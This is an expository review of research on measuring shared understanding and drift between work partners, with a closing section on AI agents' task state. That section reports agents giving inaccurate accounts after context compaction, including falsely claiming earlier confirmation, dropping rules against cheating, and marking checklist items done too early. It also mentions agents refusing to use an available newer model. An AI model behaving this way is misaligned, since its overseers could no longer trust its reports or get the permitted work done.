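GPT-4o, a 2024 model, found 71% of the instances of friction that human annotators had marked. But it flagged 495 stretches of conversation, compared with the annotators' 266, and only 40% of its flags were correct. Its score combining these two rates was 51 out of 100. Pairs of human annotators scored between 44 and 66 against each other on the same measure, so some of the model's apparent errors may reflect disagreement about what counts as friction.

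GPT-4o was more likely to miss friction late in a chat or when nobody had explicitly asked for clarification. In one misunderstanding it missed, a helper suggested checking the connection with a program called nmap, and the other person replied, "how about nmap?" That person wanted to know how to use nmap, but the helper thought they were suggesting it.

Friction appears only once a misunderstanding starts to cause trouble, and the exchange about payments went smoothly. Li, Gatt and Poesio (2025), in *Grounded Misunderstandings in Asymmetric Dialogue*, use a method better suited to such cases. They studied 128 conversations from the Map Task, an experiment in which one person describes a route so that another can draw it. The two have slightly different maps and can't see each other's. For every mention of a landmark, Li and colleagues recorded which landmark the speaker meant and which one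 the listener thought the speaker meant.

GPT-5 annotated 13,077 mentions of landmarks. In 72%, the speaker and listener had the same landmark in mind, and in 26% this was not yet settled, for example because the listener had asked for more detail. Only 1.8% were misunderstandings in which they had different landmarks in mind.

Misunderstandings were much more common when a landmark appeared twice on the speaker's map and once on the listener's. A listener who sees only one parked van, for example, has no reason to ask which van the speaker means. These landmarks accounted for 7% of mentions but 48% of misunderstandings. People misunderstood 12% of references to them, compared with 0.2% of references to landmarks that were the same on both maps.

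A tick that can mean "copied" or "checked" can cause a similar misunderstanding, because each partner knows only one meaning. An analyst with little time could therefore start with words and symbols that might refer to more than one thing, such as "done", "the backup" or "the latest version".

Clearing up a misunderstanding once may not be enough. In one conversation, two people had different meadows in mind until the listener described what was near theirs, and they settled on the listener's meadow. Later, the speaker used the same name for the other meadow, and the listener could not find it.

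Li and colleagues checked GPT-5's work on 504 mentions and found no errors in 94.4% of them. But if 1.8% of mentions involve a misunderstanding, a sample that size would contain only about nine, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of how many misunderstandings the model detects.

GPT-5 did miss one serious case. The person giving directions had mistaken the end of the route for the start, and the two people misunderstood each other for nearly half the conversation. Li and colleagues attribute the failure partly to "omniscient bias", meaning that the model could see both maps, so it overestimated how much each person knew and treated contradictions in the dialogue as noise.

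A language model that reads the server's logs and both partners' notes could make the same mistake. One possible remedy is to compile each partner's list in a separate session, using only what that partner has seen, and to bring in the logs afterwards. This would need testing, because a model with less information might invent more beliefs to fill the gaps.

### Working backwards from actions

People who say little still reveal something about their beliefs through what they do. Bayesian inference is an explicit way to reason from those actions. The analyst lists the beliefs or goals a partner might have and estimates how likely the partner's action would be under each one. The analyst then raises the probability of those that make the action more likely.

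Suppose each partner has one of two goals for tonight: to wipe the old server or to keep it running. With no other information, the analyst gives each goal a probability of 0.5, called the prior. The engineer then starts exporting the old server's settings. The analyst estimates that the probability of this action is 0.8 if the engineer plans to wipe the server and 0.3 if the engineer plans to keep it. These two numbers are the likelihoods. The updated probability that the engineer plans to wipe the server is:

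(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 8/11 ≈ 0.73

Meanwhile, the partner schedules a job on the old server for tomorrow. Suppose the likelihoods are 0.8 if the partner plans to keep the server and 0.3 if the partner plans to wipe it. The probability that the partner plans to keep it is then also 8/11. The partners have different goals if the engineer plans to wipe the server and the partner to keep it, or the other way round:

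(8/11 × 8/11) + (3/11 × 3/11) = 73/121 ≈ 0.60

This is not much higher than the analyst's starting probability of 0.50. If each partner then took a second action that was as informative as their first and pointed the same way, the probability would rise to 0.78.

The result depends heavily on the prior. The calculation treats the partners' goals as independent, which is unrealistic for people who have been planning together for days. If the analyst starts with a 90% chance that they have the same goal, the first two actions raise the probability that their goals differ from 0.10 to only 0.14. An analyst should therefore report the prior along with the result.

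Seo, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Towards an AI Coach to Infer Team Mental Model Alignment in Healthcare*, use the same reasoning over a whole sequence of actions:

probability of a belief ∝ prior × likelihood of action 1 × likelihood of action 2 × …

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the results for all possible beliefs still have to be scaled to add up to 1. Each likelihood also depends on the situation at the time. The program picks the most probable belief for each team member and reports a misalignment if these beliefs differ. In the database example, it would report a misalignment at a probability of 0.60.

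Seo and colleagues tested this on computer simulations of heart surgery. In one, a trainee anaesthetist has to give a drug called protamine in small doses, because giving it all at once can cause a dangerous reaction. The surgeon always expects small doses, but the trainee may not know this. The trainee was wrong about the dosing in 155 of the 300 simulated operations.

When the surgeon asked for the drug, before any mistake was possible, the program identified 119 of the 155 misalignments (76.8%). Its overall accuracy was 66.3%, which implies about 65 false alarms in the other 145 operations, so roughly one alarm in three was false. Seo and colleagues argue that false alarms matter less when the aim is to prevent a life-threatening mistake, although staff might still start ignoring them.

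In the other simulation, a nurse had to fetch either sutures or a scalpel and might have misunderstood which one a colleague wanted. The program detected 75.9% of misunderstandings a few steps after the request, and 98.5% when it had the whole sequence. Waiting makes the inference easier but leaves less time to prevent the mistake.

These figures are probably a best case, because the simulated staff followed rules that the researchers had written and that were available to the program. Under one rule, trainees who understood the procedure spoke up more often, which gave the program a clue before the drug was needed. Real trainees who understand the procedure might instead stay quiet because they are confident.

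*Automated Task-Time Interventions to Improve Teamwork using Imitation Learning* (Seo, Han and Unhelkar, 2023) describes a later system that learns from records of past tasks how team members behave. Its accuracy in identifying what each member was trying to do was over 80% in two of four simulated tasks and about 60% in the other two.

This system also decides when to intervene. It estimates how well the team will do if its members keep their current goals and how well it could do with the best combination of goals, and it interrupts only if the expected gain is large enough to justify the disruption. Harmless differences therefore need not lead to an intervention. In a simulated flood, two rescuers may sensibly head for different places if one person can handle each, but they have to meet at a broken bridge that takes two people to repair. With suitable settings, a small number of interventions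 improved results in all four tasks. However, the simulated team members accepted every recommendation, and no real people took part.

Soares, Pyarelal and Barnard (2021), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Human Teams to Infer False Beliefs*, tested a Bayesian model on real players. Teams of three searched a collapsed building in the game Minecraft and left numbered markers to tell each other what they had found. For two players, marker 1 meant "no victim here" and marker 2 meant "regular victim here". The third player's instructions swapped these meanings, and nobody warned the team that their instructions might differ. This closely resembles the engineer and the partner reading a tick in different ways.

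The model tracked which victims appeared on each player's screen and which markers the player then placed. A player who placed marker 1 soon after seeing a victim probably had the swapped instructions. The model also allowed that a team might have settled on one meaning, in which case a player might use a marker contrary to their own instructions.

In tests on 52 missions, the model identified the player with the swapped instructions 65% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. On another 12 missions, it scored 41% and human observers scored 33%, no better than guessing. The difference between the model and the observers was only about one correct answer.

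Most of the model's errors occurred when players rarely used the markers or gave them a new purpose. One player used marker 2 for rooms full of rubble, which the model treated as evidence of the swapped instructions. The model was given information that an analyst would rarely have, namely that exactly one player had different instructions and what the difference was. But it did not use what the players said to each other, which might have improved its inferences.

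### Testing inferences against what partners report

Many studies check inferred beliefs against the judgments of outside annotators, but annotators are also inferring, so it is hard to know whether an inferred belief is correct. In Kowalyshyn and Scheutz's 2025 study, the video showed annotators what the searcher saw but not how the searcher interpreted it. An annotator and a language model that read the same transcript can also make the same mistake. If both wrongly concluded from the partner's "yes" that the partner thought payments had been checked, their agreement would make the inference look accurate.

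Partners' own reports during the task provide a more independent test. *MindCraft* (Bara, CH-Wang and Chai, 2021) collected such reports from pairs playing 100 games of Minecraft. Each player had only part of the instructions for making a particular material, so they had to share what they knew by text chat. Every 75 seconds the game paused, as in a freeze probe, and both players answered three questions about what they had made, what each knew how to make and what each was doing at that moment.

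The questions came in matching pairs. If one player had to say whether they had made blue wool, the other had to say whether their partner had made it. Bara and colleagues counted matching answers as common ground.

Players agreed about finished work around 80% of the time throughout the game. Their agreement about what each was currently doing rose from only about 12% at the start to more than 60% by the end. Players could see finished blocks for themselves, but they couldn't always tell from half-finished work what their partner was trying to make. Pairs who disagreed about a current task had exchanged fewer messages beforehand. Being asked the questions may also explain some of the rise in agreement.

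Bara and colleagues also trained models to predict the players' answers. They found that shared surroundings and the players' visible activities shaped players' understanding of each other more than language did. This supports using logs as well as messages to infer beliefs.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Humans' ALMANAC*, collected reports about individual actions. Twenty-five pairs did an online version of the Map Task, in which a Guide gives directions and a Follower draws the route. When the drawing was 25%, 50% and 75% complete, participants spent 10 to 20 seconds describing aloud the team's goal, their partner's intention and their own reasoning. Immediately afterwards, they reviewed screenshots of their actions and labelled each action. The dataset contains 2,987 labelled actions.

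Labelling actions afterwards disturbs the work less than constant questions, but people may misremember their reasons or make them sound neater than they were. To check this, Chen and colleagues compared what participants said at the checkpoints with their later explanations. Participants' statements were closer in meaning to their own explanations (0.43, where 1 means identical) than to other participants' (0.33). However, the labelling screen showed participants what they had said at the nearest checkpoint, so some of this similarity may come from rereading it.

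More recently, Chen and colleagues used the dataset to test several language models. They gave each model a participant's profile, earlier actions and earlier labels, then asked it to predict the next label. The table shows the range of results for GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet. The last column gives the average share of the most common label in the test sessions, which is roughly what a model could score by always choosing that label.

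| What the model predicted | Guide | Follower | Most common label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team's goal | 35–48% | 68–75% | 57% |
| Partner's intention | 36–51% | 70–76% | 65% |
| Own reasoning | 27–32% | 55–60% | 42% |

The models predicted Followers' labels somewhat better than this rough baseline but did worse for Guides. Chen and colleagues suggest that Followers were easier to predict because they were responding to explicit instructions, while Guides did more planning that they never put into words. These results aren't directly comparable with those from 2025, because the models here had to predict a person's next state of mind and could see that person's earlier labels. But they suggest that newer models still had trouble inferring people's unstated reasons.

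ALMANAC's labels are limited as a measure of divergence because, like perceived-similarity questionnaires, they record whether people felt they shared an understanding, not what each believed about the route. MindCraft's paired questions about finished work are closer to what the engineer needs, because they compare two people's beliefs about the same fact, and the game's log shows who is right.

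For the database move, an analyst could infer both lists from the messages and logs, then ask each partner separately about a random sample of tables. Comparing the answers with the lists would show how many inferred beliefs the partners did not hold, and how many beliefs they did hold were missing from the lists. The analyst should complete the lists before seeing any answers, and the sample should include tables that nobody has mentioned.

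## Measuring repeatedly and telling drift from noise

A single comparison of partners' answers, ratings or inferred beliefs shows how far apart the partners are at that moment. To detect drift, an analyst has to measure repeatedly and know how much the scores would vary even if nothing had changed.

### Whether partners converge or drift apart

In *Cognitive divergence and shared mental models in software development project teams*, Levesque, Wilson and Wholey (2001) found that team members' mental models of the group's work and of each other's expertise did not become more similar over time, as they had expected and as researchers have often assumed. As members' roles became more specialised, they interacted less, and their shared mental models declined along with the interaction.

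In the database move, the engineer might take over all dealings with the hosting company while the partner does all the copying. This saves time, but they talk less, so the engineer has fewer chances to learn what a tick means. Levesque and colleagues used statistical modelling to infer this chain from specialisation to divergence, so it is plausible but not proven.

McComb (2005), in *Exploring the Content of Shared Mental Models in Project Teams*, found convergence instead, mostly in the first week. At four points in a semester, 102 business students in 25 teams described their project's goals and how their team worked, communicated and organised itself. Agreement on the last three rose significantly between the first questionnaire, just after the project briefing, and the second, a week later. Agreement about goals did not, perhaps because the briefing had already explained them. The descriptions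 later became more detailed, but agreement stayed high. Both studies' results could be explained by partners converging while they set up the work and diverging once they divide it, but neither study tested this.

Simulated space missions offer some of the most frequent measurements. In *Think like a team*, DeChurch, Lungeanu and Contractor (2023) studied eight four-person crews who each spent 45 days in a NASA habitat, and a six-person crew who spent 120 days in a facility in Moscow. Crew members rated how closely eight parts of their work were related, 38 times in each shorter mission and 35 times in the long one. The similarity of crewmates' ratings rose slightly in the first four crews. In the next four it varied, then fell in the last quarter of the mission. In the 120-day crew it declined until a small recovery near the end.

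These scores are easy to misread because they are based on distance, and two people who chose their ratings at random would score about 0.53 on average. The lowest score that DeChurch and colleagues analysed for the 45-day crews was 0.55, barely better than random. The 120-day crew also produced fewer ideas in creative tasks as its similarity fell. But with only one crew, anything else that worsened over those four months would show the same relationship.

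*In a world of their own...Team cognition in long-term cohabitating teams* (Plummer, 2019) analysed nine crews from the same NASA programme, four of which appear to be among DeChurch and colleagues' eight. The similarity of their task models tended to rise for about the first two weeks and then level off, but the trends differed widely between crews. Differences between crews accounted for 79% of the variation in similarity. A score that is normal for one crew could therefore be a warning sign in another, so it makes more sense to compare partners with their own earlier scores than with a general standard.

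An average can also hide one person's drift. In one of Plummer's crews, members wrote down each day what challenges they expected. The overlap between the flight engineer's themes and the other members' fell from 0.44 early in the mission to 0.26 in the middle and 0.13 at the end, while the overlap among the others held roughly steady or dipped and then recovered. Other surveys suggested that the engineer was becoming an outcast. But the engineer had begun to name fewer challenges, which can lower the overlap by itself. If one person names two themes and another names eight, the overlap can't exceed 0.25.

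People's own sense of being aligned may follow a different course. van Rensburg, Santos and de Jong (2023), in *Sharing time and goals in dyads*, surveyed 88 pairs of leaders and team members who had worked together for between one month and ten and a half years. Pairs who had worked together longer felt that they shared more understanding (a correlation of 0.41). But the researchers surveyed each pair only once, and pairs who get on badly may split up sooner, which would leave mostly well-matched pairs among the long-standing ones. Santos, Li and de Jong (2023), in *Tracking individual trajectories of perceived shared mental models*, questioned more than 300 members of new project teams six times in 12 weeks. Some people's sense of shared understanding rose, while other people's fell or hardly changed.

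A change of personnel complicates repeated measurements. Bedwell (2019), in *Adaptive Team Performance*, ran an experiment with 60 student teams in a simulated emergency waiting room. Some three-person teams lost a member halfway through. The remaining members' ratings of how the team worked were further apart than those of members of intact two-person teams, but correlations between members' ratings showed no such difference. Teams that had a member replaced did not differ significantly from intact teams in their models of the task or of how the team worked. Bedwell measured the models only after the change, so the results cannot show how much any team's models had shifted. When a partner is replaced during a long job, the analyst should question both original partners before the handover if possible, and start a new baseline afterwards.

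Few studies follow the same people for weeks. Plummer calls research on team cognition over time sparse, and says most earlier studies found no growth in similarity or some decline. DeChurch and colleagues point out that the meta-analyses linking shared mental models to performance compare different teams, not the same team at different times. *Missing Team Dynamics?*, a review of research on team development, reports that studies of change in teams lagged behind theory for many years, but that the situation is improving. An analyst therefore can't assume that partners will converge or drift, and has to measure the pair in question.

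### Planning a series of probes

The first measurement should come soon after the briefing, when both partners have heard the same account of the job. McComb's results suggest that one early measurement is not enough, because agreement about working methods was still rising a week later. If the analyst used only the first score as the baseline, later drift could cancel that early rise and go unnoticed. It is safer to measure again once the partners have settled into the work, and to average several early probes. For a three-day job, this might mean one probe after the briefing and two more on the first day.

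The probes should share a core of questions with fixed wording. For example, "Which tables have passed their check?" can be asked on the first day and the last, even though the answer may change. The core should include slow-changing items, such as what a tick means and who is responsible for the final decision. It might also cover who is working on the job, since *Constructing the Team*, a study of 38 software and product development teams, proposes that members' ideas of who belongs to the team increasingly diverge as conditions change.

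Other questions should rotate. In a 12-item probe, eight items could form the core and four could come at random from a larger pool. Rotation covers more of the job and makes it harder for partners to prepare. The analyst should report the core separately, because a drop in the total might only mean that this week's rotating questions were harder.

How often to ask depends on how quickly the facts change and how long a divergence can last before it causes damage. A disagreement that lasts six hours has only a one in four chance of coinciding with a daily probe. Questions about the state of individual tables might therefore need asking every few hours, while a question about what a tick means could wait a week on a longer project, but should be asked before any step that depends on the answer.

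Regular probes can also miss the moments of greatest risk. The analyst should add a probe after any event that only one partner saw, such as a check that timed out while the engineer was asleep. The server could trigger these probes automatically from its logs. The analyst should leave their results out of the trend, because they were timed for moments when divergence was likely. A few extra probes at random times would stop partners from learning that an unscheduled question means something has gone wrong.

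### How much of a fall is noise

Suppose the engineer and the partner agree on 10 of 12 items on Monday and 8 of 12 on Thursday. Their agreement has fallen from 0.83 to 0.67, a drop of 0.17. If the items are independent samples from everything both partners need to know, the standard error of the drop is:

standard error = √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂) = √(0.83 × 0.17/12 + 0.67 × 0.33/12) ≈ 0.17

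Here p₁ and p₂ are the two levels of agreement, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of items. The drop is about as large as its standard error. The 95% confidence interval runs from a rise of 0.17 to a fall of 0.51, so the scores are compatible with serious drift, no drift or some improvement.

The individual disagreements are still real, even if it is uncertain whether the partners' mental models are diverging across the job as a whole. If one of Thursday's four disagreements is about whether the payments check finished, the engineer should resolve it immediately.

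Items are also rarely independent. One misunderstanding about ticks could produce wrong answers about several tables. If the 12 items form four groups of three, and the results within each group correlate at 0.5, they provide only as much information as six independent items, and the standard error rises to about 0.25.

Repeating the same items changes the calculation, because the analyst can count how many moved into or out of agreement. In the simplest case, two items moved out and none moved in, but two changes would go the same way half the time if both directions were equally likely. It would take six changes, all in the same direction, to bring that probability below 5%.

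Asking more questions reduces the noise, but halving the standard error takes four times as many items. A drop from 0.83 to 0.67 reaches the usual 5% significance threshold with about 50 separate items in each probe. Few partners would answer that many questions twice a day, and even if they did, a real drop of that size would give a significant result only about half the time.

Pooling several probes is more practical. Four probes of 12 items each, with no item repeated, provide 48 answers, so comparing one week's four probes with the next week's reduces the standard error to about 0.09. Using the same 12 items in all four probes gives less information, because an uncorrected misunderstanding is counted again each time. Pooling also makes it harder to tell when agreement changed, since a sudden fall on Thursday would be averaged with three days of good agreement.

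### Keeping a running chart

Before starting a running chart, the analyst decides what pattern will count as an alarm. The analyst then plots the level of agreement after each probe, without waiting for the end of the week. The table compares four possible alarm rules for a 12-item probe, assuming independent items, a stable baseline of 10 agreements out of 12, and a sudden, lasting fall to 8 out of 12.

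| Alarm rule | Average number of probes before a false alarm | Average number of probes to detect the fall |
|---|---|---|
| 8 or fewer agreements once | 8 | 1.6 |
| 8 or fewer agreements twice in a row | 72 | 4.4 |
| 6 or fewer agreements once | 126 | 5.6 |
| Running total of extra disagreements reaches 4 | 175 | 4.3 |

The first rule is quick but would often interrupt partners whose models differed no more than usual. The last rule is a cumulative sum chart, a standard tool in quality control. After each probe, the analyst adds the number of disagreements minus three to a running total, and resets the total to zero if it would become negative. Three is halfway between the two disagreements expected at baseline and the four expected after the fall. If successive probes find 2, 4, 4 and 5 disagreements, the total goes from 0 to 1, 2 and 4, and the fourth probe raises the alarm.

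The running total detects the fall sooner than the second and third rules and gives fewer false alarms, because it combines several slightly bad results. But with two probes a day, it would still take about two days to detect the fall. Charts like this suit projects that last for weeks. In the three-day database move, the engineer could have wiped the old server before the alarm.

Space researchers have considered automated monitoring too. SONIC, a research group at Northwestern University, describes a NASA-funded project that ends by evaluating a dashboard to detect problems with crews' shared mental models and suggest remedies. It draws on computer modelling, the language crews use and human checks. Any such system needs an alarm rule, and the rates in the table would have to be checked against real partners, because their items are related and their baseline may move.

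### When questions realign the partners

Repeated questioning can reduce the drift it is supposed to measure, because partners may start looking things up before each round and talking more about the subjects it covers.

Some training methods use this effect deliberately. Van Rensburg and colleagues recommend concept mapping and joint reflection to help partners build a shared understanding, and *Process mapping and shared cognition* makes a similar case for having teams map how a process works. These exercises involve discussion, so they probably have stronger effects than just answering questions, but they still give reason to suspect that repeated probes change the mental models they are meant to measure.

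The early rise in similarity that Plummer found might reflect growing understanding, practice with the same 28 pairs of concepts, or conversations that the ratings prompted. The space studies can't separate these explanations, because every crew completed the ratings throughout its mission. A comparison group of crews that completed the ratings only at the start and end would help.

Suppose randomly chosen pairs answer regular probes, while other pairs are questioned only once, near the end. If the probed pairs agree on 85% of the final items and the other pairs agree on 70%, the probes probably raised agreement by about 15 percentage points. This comparison requires both groups to do similar jobs and answer the same final questions.

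When there is only one pair, the analyst can hold back some questions instead. Of 24 comparable questions, 12 chosen at random go into the regular probes and the other 12 appear only in the last one. If the partners agree in the last probe on 11 of the repeated questions and 8 of the held-back ones, the difference in agreement rates is 0.25, with a standard error of about 0.16. That suggests reactivity but doesn't establish it. The same average difference across 20 pairs would have a standard error of about 0.04 and be much more convincing.

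Held-back items tend to underestimate reactivity. A question about the orders table may prompt the engineer to check every table, including payments, which improves the answers to both sets of items. Detecting this wider effect requires a comparison with pairs who have had no regular probes. Steady agreement on the core items doesn't prove that partners remain aligned on everything else, because they may have learned to keep track of the 12 things they are always asked about.

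### Specialisation, learning and harmful drift

A real fall in agreement may be harmless, because partners who specialise will diverge on a questionnaire that covers the whole job. Before the work starts, the analyst should list the items that both partners need to know and score those separately. If the list has to change with the partners' roles, the analyst should record the date and the reason, to guard against someone removing an awkward item after seeing the answers.

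Levesque and colleagues' findings suggest that the shared items still need closer attention when partners specialise, because partners who divide up the work may also stop talking about the parts that connect. For the other items, it is useful to ask both what the answer is and who would know it.

Agreement can also fall because one partner has learned something the other hasn't yet. Suppose an engineer and their partner both wrongly believe that last night's backup ran. When the partner reads the logs and sees that it didn't, the two disagree, but the partner is now right. Once the partner tells the engineer, they agree again and both are right. The discovery would look like a setback on a chart that showed only agreement.

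Comparing both partners' answers with the reference state distinguishes these cases.

| Change since the last probe | Likely explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement falls only on items that one partner needs | Specialisation | Check that each knows whom to ask |
| Agreement falls on a shared item and one partner has become more accurate | One partner learned first | See that the news reaches the other |
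| Agreement falls on a shared item and one partner has become less accurate | One partner missed a change or misunderstood something | Correct the belief and look for its cause |
| Agreement is steady but both partners have become less accurate | Both missed a change | Send both back to the reference state |

When one partner learns something before the other, the resulting disagreement becomes harmful if the discovery doesn't reach the other partner. The analyst can record how long each such disagreement lasts. It is normal for one to disappear within an hour, but one that is still there after three probes suggests that the partners' way of sharing discoveries has failed.

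Research on performance also suggests that falling similarity is not always bad. *Evolving team cognition* tracked how similarly members of command-and-control teams understood the current situation. Teams whose similarity rose tended to be more effective than those whose similarity stayed the same, but not more than those whose similarity fell. Plummer's crews with more similar models of teamwork tended to do better on a coordination task but worse on creative tasks. For a job like the database move, where the final steps depend on close coordination, a fall in similarity on shared items is more concerning than it would be during early brainstorming.

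### Weighting items by what a mistake would cost

Counting disagreements treats a wrong belief about the colour of a label as equal to a wrong belief about the payments data. To avoid this, the analyst can give each item a weight based on what it would cost if someone acted on the mistake:

weighted divergence = total weight of the disputed items / total weight of all items

Suppose a mistake about any of ten minor items would take one hour to fix, while a mistake about either the payments check or the backup would take 45 hours. If each item is weighted by its hours, the weights add up to 100. If the partners disagree about four minor items, their unweighted divergence is 0.33 and their weighted divergence is 0.04. If they disagree only about the payments check, the figures are 0.08 and 0.45.

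The weights should reflect how likely someone is to act on a mistaken belief and how much damage that would do. A mistake about payments matters more on the afternoon before the engineer wipes the old server than on the first morning. The analyst should set the weights, and any rule for changing them, before seeing the answers.

Weighting makes the score noisier, because a few items dominate it. In this example, the weighted score is about as variable as an unweighted score based on two or three items. The unweighted score is therefore better for judging whether there is a trend, though the weighted one is better for deciding what to fix first.

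### Setting the alarm threshold

The right threshold depends on the costs of both misses and false alarms. The average cost per probe is:

expected cost = chance of drift × miss rate × cost of a miss + chance of no drift × false alarm rate × cost of a false alarm

The table applies this to the 12-item probe. It assumes that in one probe out of ten, the partners' agreement has really fallen from 10 items to 8. A false alarm wastes one hour. The last two columns show the expected number of hours lost if a miss wastes two hours or ten.

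| Alarm if partners agree on | False alarm rate | Miss rate | Cost if a miss costs 2 hours | Cost if a miss costs 10 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 items or fewer | 32% | 18% | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| 8 items or fewer | 13% | 39% | 0.19 | 0.51 |
| 7 items or fewer | 4% | 63% | 0.16 | 0.66 |
| 6 items or fewer | 1% | 82% | 0.17 | 0.83 |

The best of these thresholds is seven agreements or fewer if missing a drift wastes two hours, and nine or fewer if it wastes ten. The higher threshold is worth using in that case even though it would raise an alarm on about a third of the probes taken when nothing has changed. The best threshold also depends on how common drift is, which the analyst may have to guess at first and revise as the job goes on.

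The engineer should check before any irreversible step, even if there has been no alarm. If confirming the payments copy takes half an hour and reconstructing lost payments would take 200 hours, confirming is worthwhile whenever the chance of a mistake exceeds 1 in 400. A 12-item probe can't show that the risk is lower than that, so the engineer should check the payments table against the logs before wiping the server, however well the partners' answers have matched.

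## Finding out what an AI agent takes the task state to be

If the engineer's partner in the database move is an AI agent, an analyst has far more to read than with a human colleague: the agent's plan, notes, commands, progress reports and answers to questions. These sources can contradict one another, so the analyst has to decide which to compare with the engineer's beliefs.

### What stands in for a mental model

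*Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams* (Lindley, Burlin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes human mental models, machine representations and observable compatibility of action. The engineer's belief that a tick means "copied and checked" is part of a mental model. A line in the agent's plan file that marks payments as done is a machine representation. If the agent waits for the check to finish before it wipes the old server, its action is compatible with what the engineer expects. The action could be compatible even if the plan file is wrong, for example because the copying tool blocks the wipe.

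The argument for comparing an agent's record with a person's beliefs is that both affect what happens next, and someone who knows them can often predict it. In an experiment described below, Woolford and Suzuki (2026), in *Wait...what was I doing?*, changed only how an agent's history was shortened, and its choices changed too. They use words like "belief" and "intention" to interpret the agent's behaviour, without claiming to describe what goes on inside the model. This interpretation is enough for finding a discrepancy, because an agent whose record wrongly lists payments as checked may wipe the server whether or not it believes anything in the human sense.

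In *Expansion of situations theory for exploring shared awareness in human-intelligent autonomous systems*, Humr, Canan and Demir (2024) argue that autonomous systems cannot share situation awareness with people. They think such systems lack enough variety in their responses to match the situations they meet, the ability to reason about what would have happened otherwise, and a pain-or-pleasure signal that something matters. Their argument is conceptual and covers systems from drones to the Mars Rover, so it does not test today's language-model agents.

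An engineer who knows that the check never finished will probably see the danger in wiping the old server, but an agent with the same fact in its notes may not. Analysts should therefore report whether the engineer's belief matches the agent's record, without calling a match a shared mental model.

### The context window and compaction

At every step, the agent's software sends the language model a text called the context, which contains its instructions, the conversation so far and the results of earlier commands. The model outputs either a reply or another command to run. The context window is the most text the model can take in at once, measured in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Some current models accept a million tokens.

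A three-day job can produce more text than that. The software then shortens the history, usually by having the model summarise it, and the agent carries on from the summary, a process called context compaction. The full history often stays in storage, but *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) explains that summarising it afresh for every request would cost too much. In their example, reducing 800,000 tokens to 100,000 costs $13 and takes about 26 minutes. Later compactions therefore summarise earlier summaries.

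The current context is the best guide to what information the agent is using, since information outside it can affect the next step only if the agent looks it up. But the context may contain both an old statement and its correction, and a reader can't tell from it which one the agent will follow. A summary may also contain a claim that contradicts the work it summarises.

Woolford and Suzuki studied a session in which an agent had to keep stray line breaks out of text copied from a terminal program. In its reasoning, the agent decided to intercept the program's own copy function. Compaction occurred before it had built anything, and afterwards it told its user that this approach was impossible. Woolford and Suzuki reran the session many times from just before the compaction.

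| How the software handled the history | Runs that kept to the decision |
|---|---|
| No compaction | 15 of 15 |
| The researchers' own method, which keeps the agent's visible messages word for word | 24 of 35 |
| Default summary | 13 of 35 |
| Another method, which keeps only recent messages word for word | 12 of 35 |

Of the 35 default summaries, 26 stated flatly that the interception could not be done, although the agent had already worked out how to do it. Some agents then treated this as their own finding, and one wrote "I confirmed earlier". The results come from a single session, chosen because compaction had gone wrong in it, so they don't show how common the problem is. But they show that an agent questioned after compaction may confidently contradict what it decided shortly before.

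Compaction does not affect all information equally. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) tested agents on long software and research tasks. For two models with million-token windows, scores hardly changed when compaction began earlier and so happened more often. But one set of tasks came with three rules against cheating, and on average about one was missing from the first summary and about two from the tenth. Salle and colleagues explain that agents could recover their progress by re-reading their files, but the rules existed only in the conversation.

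In the real coding sessions they also studied, compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what not to do about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. In the database move, the copied tables would survive compaction because they are on the new server. The agreement about what a tick means might exist only in a message from the first morning, so it is more likely to be lost.

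Compaction can also reduce performance. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CompAct-Bench*, selected 200 tasks that had been solved in all three trial runs before compaction. Average accuracy after compaction was 56.7%. Some of that fall might have happened without compaction, because a task solved three times in a row can still fail on the fourth attempt.

Long lists are especially vulnerable to compaction. Tirmazi and colleagues put 15,000 items through Anthropic's compaction service and told it that later questions would only be about whether an item was on the list. The answers were little better than guesses. A list of 40 tables is much easier to preserve, but it still belongs in a file rather than a summary. An analyst should also save the context before and after every compaction, so that they can trace a changed answer to the summary that caused it.

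### Plans and to-do files

A plan shows what the agent intended to do and, if the agent ticks items off, which ones it has marked as finished. The plan can be misleading because the agent may depart from it without updating it, or tick off an item too early.

An agent may also have more than one plan. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, analysed 5,851 real coding sessions. In the 535 that contained both a to-do list and a prose plan, the two overlapped little (a score of 0.275, where 1 means identical). The lists tended to be written early and to follow the user's request, while the prose plans came later and covered the next few steps. Analysts should therefore specify which plan they are using.

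Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also measured how far agents departed from their plans:

divergence from plan = 1 − (planned steps that appear in the log in the planned order / all planned steps)

One measure of divergence compares the types of step an agent planned with the types in its log, such as reading a file, editing one or running a command. Suppose the agent planned to copy payments, check the copy and tick the item off its checklist. If the log contains a copy command, a check command that timed out and an edit to the checklist, the measured divergence is zero, because the agent took every type of step it had planned and the measure ignores whether the check worked.

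### Notes, memory and context files

Notes that an agent saves to disk survive compaction, which makes them useful in long jobs. But like a checklist, they can go out of date, for example if the engineer reloads the payments table overnight.

There is little direct evidence on how often agents act on stale files. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest. It examined 20,574 real coding sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something an agent had done. In 11.56% of these, the agent had misread the code, the state of the system or how something worked. Stale files are only one possible cause of these errors, since agents also relied on outdated knowledge from their training, for instance by refusing to use a newer AI model that was available.

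The existence of a note does not show that the agent has used it. Salle and colleagues saved the full history to a file before each compaction and told the agent where the file was. This did not improve scores, and one model did worse on one benchmark. In Woolford and Suzuki's experiment, agents could look up their history. When the software explained what compaction had removed, 8 of 37 lookups concerned earlier designs or decisions, compared with none of 37 without that explanation.

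Many projects also contain context files, which people or agents write to tell an agent about the project. Lindley and colleagues report that Gloaguen and colleagues (2026) found that these files raised running costs without generally improving task success. This result is about performance rather than the accuracy of an agent's record, but it is another reason not to assume that an agent has absorbed a file's contents. The log can at least show whether the agent opened the file.

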